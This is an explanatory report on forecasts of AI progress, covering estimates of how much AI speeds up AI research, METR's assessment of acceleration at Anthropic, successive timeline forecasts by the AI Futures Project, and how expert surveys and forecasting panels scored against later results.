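People are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In METR's first trial, they overestimated the benefit by about 40 percentage points. The 4x figure comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026. The company was cautious about the figure, estimating that AI was making its overall progress less than twice as fast because research also needs computation. When it followed up early claims that Mythos had made a major research contribution on its own, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought,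 or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

Greenblatt objected that nobody outside the company knew what the staff had been asked. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives the strictest reading, which is that AI helps as much as if every employee worked four times as fast without it, including in meetings and when thinking. He thought this very unlikely. His best guess was about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. If he came to believe 4x, his median forecast for the Automated Coder would drop from four years away to about 1.3 years.

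He also disagreed with Anthropic about what such an uplift would do. In his rough model, the speed of algorithmic research is

(labor speedup)^0.55 × (growth in computation for experiments)^0.45

and algorithms account for two-thirds of AI progress. A 4x speedup with no additional computation makes research about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling overall progress would take a speedup of about 5.3x. Anthropic had estimated that it would take roughly ten times the uplift its staff reported, or about 40x. Either the company had a much more pessimistic model of research than Greenblatt's, or its survey numbers didn't mean what they appeared to mean.

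A larger survey supports the second explanation. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about both the speed and the value of their work. Speed can rise more than value when, for example, people use AI to quickly build interactive dashboards that wouldn't have been worth building without it. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but put the increase in value at only 1.4x to 2x, depending on the wording. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR was able to look at the public work of two people who claimed tenfold gains in value, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

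Kokotajlo accepted that Anthropic's employees probably overestimated their uplift, but he argued, correctly, that a constant exaggeration affects the starting point and not the growth rate. This makes the method more reliable than it looks. If people report three times the true value of uplift minus one, the real date is 1.6 doublings, or about eight months, later than the method predicts.

But the growth rate comes from the same kind of survey. In Anthropic's employee surveys, uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which means that uplift minus one doubled about every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos was above Anthropic's usual capability trend, and Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. According to METR, the surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents, while the one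 for Mythos was a Slack poll of 130 people, so a trend across them is weak evidence. METR's own respondents, looking back, put the value gain at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x a year later, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. They expected only 2.5x by March 2027, which would be much slower growth.

Records of actual output avoid some of these problems. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) estimated productivity gains from Anthropic's report that each contributor was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. In his simplest economic model, a researcher who spent half the working day coding before AI, and gets no help with anything else, becomes √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. Assuming that coding and other work are better or worse substitutes for each other barely changes the result.

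The main difficulty is that AI writes longer code. In METR's first trial, developers using AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a finished task. Kwa's central figure is that Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be. If so, eight times the code becomes about 4.4 times, and the productivity gain falls to 2.1x. Some of the remaining code is also barely useful. Kwa's own estimate was about 2.5x, though others at METR disagreed. His result covers all of a researcher's work, so the uplift on coding alone would be higher, which makes Kokotajlo's 2x look cautious. The trial and the surveys don't settle the matter, but together they make both 1.04x and a literal 4x hard to defend.

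### Revenue and the August forecasts

The revenue method fits a curve that relates a leading company's annualized revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points, about a year's progress. The group then guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. In December, the group had extrapolated revenue over time instead. The new method improves on that because it can account for a slowdown in computing or for AI speeding up research.

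Companies report revenue, so current revenue is better known than current uplift. The required revenue is much less certain. The authors expected revenue growth to slow to between five- and sevenfold a year. At sixfold a year, a tenfold error in the required revenue would move the date by 15 months. Revenue also depends on prices and on how many chips a company sets aside for customers.

Each author weighted the three methods, giving most weight to uplift. All three gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which struck him because he had guessed the inputs without working out the results. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same person chose every set of inputs and already had a view of the answer. The group admitted that its members might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing forecasts. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he chose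 his uplift inputs.

Brendan Halstead, a new co-author, published his forecast alongside theirs. The dates below are for the Automated Coder.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's median is six months earlier than the simple uplift model's date because uplift in the full model grows faster as AI automates more of the work. Halstead thought the full model was overconfident and lowered its probability of arrival by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. He also mentioned early, unpublished results from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. If those results hold up, the second stage may be shorter than Greenblatt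 expected in the spring.

For its August dates, the group also assumed that AI would develop as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Its earlier forecasts had been unclear about this, though some authors had already been assuming it. Some of the small shift since April could therefore come from the new condition, and the dates are not unconditional predictions of when these systems will appear.

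Lifland had ended up almost where he started, since in April 2025 he had expected the slightly stronger Superhuman Coder in 2030. A reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was again less than two and a half years away, and asked why the two men's forecasts weren't getting closer together. Their medians for the Automated Coder were a little over two years apart in both January and August, even though they had shared a model and the same evidence throughout. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning, and Kokotajlo said it was causing him "angst".

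## METR's report on Anthropic and the forecasts of November 2026

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project was estimating how much AI helped AI research from staff surveys, small trials and counts of merged code. On November 5, METR published a much closer study after spending 11 weeks at Anthropic. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Five days later, the project's forecasters all predicted that AI would probably be able to take over AI research in 2027.

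### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on work done at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 by a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

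The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It includes models Anthropic never releases, which METR dated by the day most employees could use them. Since October 2025, AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The unreleased models matter to this result. Someone who looks only at public models can argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the internal models make this much harder to argue, and that they raised Anthropic's previous estimate of 1.7 times to 1.9. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

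The true uncertainty is wider than the interval. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress had also been fairly slow for a period before late 2025, which may make the later progress look more dramatic than it was.

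When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the earlier figures were too low, part of the acceleration isn't real.

Most of the team nevertheless settled on about twice the earlier rate for well-specified tasks, though they said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. Their judgment also drew on evidence outsiders can't see.

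METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thought other non-AI factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more with AI.

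### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is one of the most important claims for forecasting 2027, but outsiders cannot check the analysis behind it.

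Anthropic told METR it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose where a redaction mattered. But readers can check the AECI analysis much more fully than the 80% figure, because METR's reasons for crediting AI are among the redactions, as Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

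Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious than its private ones, even though a company that had recently sold shares to the public might want to look fast. In August it wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of that document gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

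The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Cotra read the November report as evidence that Anthropic had now passed the factor of two as well.

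### From twice as fast to 1.7 times

The AI Futures Project wanted the part of the speedup that came from AI. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that part is 1.7 times. The simplest way to reproduce the figure is to treat AI and everything else as factors that multiply together, so that AI's 80% share of a doubling is

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

The same formula shows how much depends on METR's two uncertain numbers.

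| Overall pace compared with earlier | Speedup from AI if its share is 80% | Speedup from AI if its share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.2x | 1.1x |
| 1.4x (estimate with all developers) | 1.3x | 1.2x |
| 2x | 1.7x | 1.4x |
| 3x | 2.4x | 1.7x |

To speed up all progress by 1.7x, people's work has to speed up by much more, because research also needs computation. In Greenblatt's rough model, from his discussion of Mythos, researchers would have to work about 3.7 times as fast, compared with 5.3 times to double the pace of progress.

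Cotra's estimate is higher. She starts from a two- to threefold speedup in algorithmic progress and squares it, assuming that labor and computation matter about equally, which gives 4 to 9 times. She then raises this to perhaps 10 times to allow for ideas getting harder to find. That is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported in October, but the match isn't strong evidence. The 12 comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated that figure as very loose evidence.

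In August, forecasters had assumed a much smaller speedup. Greenblatt privately estimated then that AI made research labor 1.7 times as productive, which in his model makes overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's August model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast in November.

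The new figure is about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In February the same group had put uplift at only 17% of the scenario's pace. The scenario's prediction about uplift looked like its worst then, but now looks too cautious. If the true speedup from AI is at the bottom of METR's range, about 1.2 times, then the August inputs were roughly right.

### The new dates

Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and their chances of TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. METR's report was the largest single reason for these forecasts. In August, Kokotajlo had given the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median for the Automated Coder, an earlier milestone, had been January 2030, so his forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher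 moved at least two years earlier in under three months. The two men's forecasts had largely converged by November, after a reader asked in August why they weren't converging.

The group tried several ways of extrapolating from the new evidence.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| August model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speedup from AI in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
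| Growth in software research uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of labor uplift | Mid-2028 |

The straight-line method assumes that AI's judgment about research keeps improving at the recent, faster rate without accelerating further. It gives July or September, depending on whether it includes uncertainty in the inputs. The staff-report method starts from figures that may be inflated, but it gives the latest date because it extends uplift along a plain exponential, which the group thought might be too slow.

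The February date comes from the formal model. The group kept the model and its inputs unchanged, threw out every simulated run that didn't match the 1.7x estimate, and looked at when the researcher arrived in the remaining runs. In the typical remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. When the group also required a 1.2x speedup in May, the dates moved later because those runs had slower growth.

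This method treats the 1.7x figure as known. Suppose instead that METR would report such a figure 60% of the time if the speedup really were that large, and 10% of the time if it were smaller (both numbers are invented). Starting from the model's 4%, the chance that the speedup is that large becomes

(0.04 × 0.6) / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 20%

Someone who fully trusted the August model should therefore have remained doubtful. But the authors concluded that the model had been wrong, which is reasonable because many of its inputs were guesses. They looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion, and they warned that they had written the post quickly. The straight-line method is more persuasive than the filtered model because it needs fewer of the old assumptions. But most of the methods use data from Anthropic, so if that data were misleading, those methods would all be wrong.

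### Christiano and Mowshowitz

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, helped invent training models on human feedback, and had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Speaking as a private citizen in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer to 10% than 1%. Patel had just changed his own forecast to superintelligence by 2030.

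Besides METR's finding, Christiano cited hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that his main short-term worry was that automation would rapidly increase the quality and quantity of labor going into AI research. He wanted companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security could prevent theft.

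Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought the forecasts had moved in the right direction but that some people were overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. If nobody slowed down and nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, he would be surprised but not shocked. He noted that small errors in estimating how fast progress is accelerating can change the forecast date dramatically.

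He also thought that many people were correcting an earlier failure to update. Anthropic had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report, and he asked what else people had expected METR to find. The criticism is partly fair, since forecasters who believed that estimate would have learned little from the report. But they had good reason to discount Anthropic's estimate, because METR's own trials and surveys had found that people exaggerate how much AI helps them. Findings from an outside team with access to internal benchmark scores are also better evidence than a company's account of itself.

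### Doubts about the cause and the loop

Karthik Tadepalli accepted that Anthropic had sped up but disputed the reason. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computation used to train models. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) looked instead at the computation used to test ideas. If AI lets researchers write far more experiments, the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips to run those experiments. He calculated that AI's share of the acceleration fell below 50% when the increase in computation for experiments was counted separately.

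In Greenblatt's formula, labor contributes 55% of the combined effect when labor and experimental computation grow by the same factor. If METR's 80% is really due to both together, labor's part is roughly 0.55 × 80%, or 44%.

Without AI, nobody would have written the extra experiments, so it could still be called the ultimate cause. But the distinction matters for forecasts because a company can move its spare chips to research only once, and buying more is slow and expensive. If Tadepalli is right, better AI will speed up research less than the November forecasts suggest unless the supply of chips for experiments keeps up.

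Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubted that the feedback loop would go very far. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he and Kokotajlo debated whether AI could keep improving itself many times over with a fixed pool of computation and roughly fixed real-world data. Erdil thought there was too little evidence to give that more than a 10–20% chance over the next three years. His median forecast for full automation was 2040.

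Kokotajlo replied that weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data would disappear fairly quickly once AI ran the research. He said AI research was slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, with 2028 or 2029 also possible. Both men accepted that AI was already very capable. METR's report can't settle their disagreement, because a doubling of speed over one year is only the start of the process they were arguing about.

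The most direct challenge to the data came from the writer Ramez Naam. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style time horizons, reconstructed from the capabilities index, with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on how their own staff used AI. For September 1, the reconstructed 80% horizon was 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

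Those ratios compare the best models of that date with whatever the companies had measured. When Naam compared the same models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41, which are still very large. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon had grown much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

The 80% threshold probably exaggerates the problem. If a fifth of the requests people make at work are impossible as stated, no model can succeed 80% of the time on tasks of any length. Naam also had hardly any comparable data from Anthropic, which he criticized for not publishing it and for the redactions. Even agents that need checking every ten minutes could speed up researchers a great deal. His figures are better evidence against the 2027 forecasts, which describe an AI researcher that can be left alone for months.

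### Harder to measure

On November 20, METR published its next report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving fast and getting harder to measure. They added tasks that take people much longer than the old ones, and more tasks that call for judgment.

For months, METR had been running out of tasks hard enough to measure the best models. In January, Cotra had forecast that the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By early March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. She didn't take the exact number literally, since METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they took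 people. Anthropic's benchmarks have the same weakness, as METR noted that they were increasingly saturated, with models approaching the highest possible scores.

Models did noticeably worse on the tasks that call for judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

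Designing an evaluation is close to what a Superhuman AI Researcher would have to do, so this result counts against the 2027 forecasts. But it covers only publicly available models, and the AI Futures Project relied partly on evidence about unreleased ones.

### A different cause

Forecasters attributed the shorter timelines after o1 and o3 to a new way of training models with reinforcement learning (RL). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures of progress had sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, though perhaps only for tasks that are easy to check. Many people expected that boost to fade. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again that year or the next, once RL took up a sizable share of compute spending.

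The November forecasts assume that the cause of the speedup strengthens as AI improves. If progress stays at twice its earlier rate, the next three years will bring six years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the pace is twice the old rate in the first year and doubles in each of the next two, those three years will bring 14 years' worth. Cotra's version of this extrapolation, which she called naive, reaches superintelligence within a year. A single measurement of the current pace can't show whether Anthropic's progress is holding steady at the faster rate or still accelerating.

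METR's comparison period began in March 2024, so most of it falls after the release of o1. The doubling therefore adds to whatever reasoning models had already contributed.

RL-trained reasoning probably still plays a large part, because it produced the agents that researchers now use. Writing code for an experiment is a checkable task, the kind RL works best on. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life". RL has helped less with judgments such as choosing a research direction. AECI measures well-specified tasks, so it may show RL's strengths more clearly than its weaknesses.

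Nobody has published a figure for RL's share of the acceleration. Anthropic gave METR separate data on pretraining and RL, but the public report doesn't break down the acceleration by training stage. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the faster progress came mainly from more and better RL, from larger or better base models, or from many small improvements that AI helped researchers find.

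## Surveys, expert panels and how their forecasts scored

METR's study of Anthropic changed the minds of people who follow AI for a living. Surveys also include people who would never publish a timeline, and everyone answers the same question. Four sets of such forecasts, made between December 2024 and January 2026, can now be checked against at least some results. Most of the errors were underestimates of how fast AI would improve. The scores are less useful for deciding whose AGI date is right.

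### AI Impacts' surveys of researchers

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project, surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. The surveys' main milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assume that nothing seriously disrupts scientific work. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI Impacts Survey* that this is a very high bar, since "every task" includes physical work. But the machines only have to be feasible, not adopted.

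| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

The survey's forecast date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) presents the 2023 results, which came before reasoning models. The Metaculus date made its largest jump at about the same time. Part of the survey's 13-year shift could come from a change in whom AI Impacts invited, because it invited authors from two publication venues in 2022 and from six in 2023.

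*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' report on its December 2024 survey, has the subtitle "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that the dates moved earlier again but doesn't show by how much. OpenAI had released o1 about three months earlier, so it could have influenced the answers. o3 is a less likely influence, because OpenAI didn't announce it until December 20. Even a large change between the two surveys wouldn't show that o1 was responsible, since models had improved in many other ways since 2023.

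The results can't have influenced the debates of 2025 much either, because Grace still described them as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, dated October 31, 2025.

The method is good by the standards of such surveys. In 2023, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, offered to pay them, and kept the invitation vague so that people with strong views about AI risk would not be especially likely to reply. About 15% took the survey. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI earlier than others did but were only 84% as likely as the average researcher to respond, so the bias AI Impacts could measure probably makes the dates too late, if anything.

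The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. AI Impacts also asked when every occupation would be fully automatable. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every task in every occupation, so for any year *t*

*P*(all occupations automatable by *t*) ≥ *P*(HLMI by *t*)

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that surveyed researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, but a 50% chance of full automation of occupations only by 2116. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, assigns most questions to random subsets of respondents, so the 69-year difference probably comes from the wording and not from who answered. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. It also warns that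 people who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to become AI researchers.

Even the 2047 date depends on how the analyst combines the answers. Each researcher gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analyst fits a smooth curve to each researcher's answers and then merges the curves. Both steps involve judgment calls, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 90%, 40% and 20%. The average is 50%, so averaging the curves gives a median date of 2047. Taking the middle value instead gives only 40% by 2047, and so a later median date.

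Grace recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates. Because AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical, a change between surveys is better evidence than any single forecast date.

### The 2025 forecasting survey

Around the start of 2025, the publication AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. It recruited 421 participants, mainly through its newsletter and X. Nearly three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Epoch AI analyzed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

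These volunteers expected HLMI much sooner than the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys did. Half of them expected it by 2030, 17 years earlier than the date from the 2023 survey, which used essentially the same definition. Three-quarters also gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to something as bad as human extinction, whereas the median answer in the *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* was 5%. The arrival of o1 and o3 between the two surveys may explain some of the gap in dates. But the Metaculus forecast moved only three months between mid-2023 and the start of 2025, so most of the gap probably comes from who chose to take part.

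About half of the questions were about benchmarks related to AI research.

| Benchmark | Best score before o3 | After o3 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | | 60% | 72.6% |
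| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. But on FrontierMath, o3 already accounted for 22 of the 39 percentage points gained when OpenAI announced it in December. Forecasters who knew about that score had a much easier question than those who didn't, and the AI Digest didn't add some of the post-o3 numbers to the survey until several weeks after it opened.

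Forecasters were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, partly because some thought its tasks were especially suited to reasoning models. Epoch AI agreed with that reasoning and was puzzled that the final score wasn't higher. Forecasters were too pessimistic about Cybench. Some had not extended the existing trend, and others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best score was 66.3%, but the corrected score of 72.6% doubles the error to nearly 13 points.

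People who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but they weren't more accurate. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect benchmarks to rise quickly and still expect AGI to take decades, if they think benchmarks are a poor guide to general ability. It considers this a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose AGI forecasts are far apart.

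Revenue was the largest surprise. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Part of the error came from a stale starting figure. The survey gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Using later figures for OpenAI and Anthropic, Epoch AI put the year-end total nearer to $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure respondents saw. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the old figure accounts for roughly 40% of the error. The rest came from growth speeding up. Revenue at the leading companies had grown 3.2-fold in 2024, according to Todd, and the forecasters in effect assumed similar growth in 2025. Revenue grew about 4.7-fold that year.

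They did no better than chance on OpenAI's own risk ratings. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability of models to act autonomously, and 30% for biological and similar weapons. All three ratings rose. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens:

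(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

Lower scores are better, and someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Three questions are too few to judge anyone by, but the largest error came from underestimating how much AI could help non-experts with biology.

The forecasters also overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

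### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which compares the forecasts of AI experts with those of superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and members of the public. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the median LEAP expert expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040.

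The panel's forecasts for the near future were too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares several of these forecasts with what happened. He joined the panel in August 2025, which let him score his own forecasts too.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd 32%, most others lower | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
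| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd 23%, all three groups lower on average | 53% at end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most 3 hours, Todd 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic annualized revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

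Todd thought the time horizon was on track to reach 6 hours in December. But going from 3 hours in April to 6 in December would mean doubling in eight months, slower than even METR's long-run trend of doubling every seven months. Ramez Naam's reconstruction put the 80% horizon at 26.7 hours by September, so Todd's forecast will probably be too low as well.

In Todd's comparison, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, and experts underestimated it less. The superforecasters may have relied on a habit from geopolitics, where expecting things to stay roughly as they are is usually accurate. Someone who applied that rule to AI in 2025 would have expected growth to return to its older, slower rate.

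Relevant expertise didn't guarantee a better forecast. At the start of 2025, the AI Digest's mostly junior volunteers expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of that year. Later in 2025, most LEAP panelists expected less than 32% by the end of 2026. The volunteers were right, and the panelists' error grew very large in 2026. This is only one question, though, and a group that expects fast progress will look accurate whenever progress is fast.

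Some of the rise to 94% may come from the correction of FrontierMath's faulty problems in June 2026. But the forecasts were too low even without the correction, since the score had already passed them by the end of 2025.

### Cotra's ten predictions

Ajeya Cotra, who came third among the AI Digest's 421 forecasters, made ten predictions in mid-January 2026 about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. In each of five areas, she gave an easier task about an 80% chance and a harder one about 20%. She scored the predictions as of August 13 in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), leaving much of the checking to two AI models.

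| Area | Task with an 80% chance | Status | Task with a 20% chance | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Play Slay the Spire 2 as well as a top player with 50 hours' practice | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not done |
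| Video | Make a coherent four-minute story | Close | Make a short film of festival standard, over ten minutes long | Not done, but possible by December |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as an acclaimed one | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |

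The status of some tasks was a matter of opinion. One of the AI models rated it likely that an AI had already organized a birthday party without anyone reporting it. Cotra disagreed. She thought an agent might manage it, but only with more setup and expense than anyone would want for a child's party. For the journal paper, AI had found the mathematics, but several people told Cotra that it couldn't yet explain its results well enough to write the paper alone.

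Cotra's overall impression was that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. A rough count supports the lower end of that range. Her probabilities imply that about five of the ten tasks would be done by the end of December (four of the easier ones and one of the harder ones). About 60% of the period had passed by August 13, so at a steady pace three would have been done. She counted about four, if one includes the visual novel and the journal paper.

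With only ten tasks, one extra success could easily be luck. Even if the tasks were independent, the number done by August would typically vary by more than one either way, and because they aren't, the uncertainty is larger. Cotra's earlier underestimate of METR's time horizon is stronger evidence that she was too cautious, because by early March the best models had already reached half her year-end figure and needed only one more doubling.

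Cotra didn't think the results meant she had to raise her probabilities for the most extreme outcomes, such as AI replacing a leading company's technical staff. She had picked the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make tasks easier for AI. Organizing the wedding is the hardest of them to specify because it involves venues, caterers and guests who change their minds. She thought agents' weak reliability and judgment would be a serious handicap there.

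### Todd's scoring of forecasters, including himself

Todd's comparison, written on October 24, 2026, covers about 18 months of progress. He found that AI company leaders were almost the only people who had been too optimistic, and only slightly. In his view, someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code fits this, since it came true for Anthropic's own products four to seven months late.

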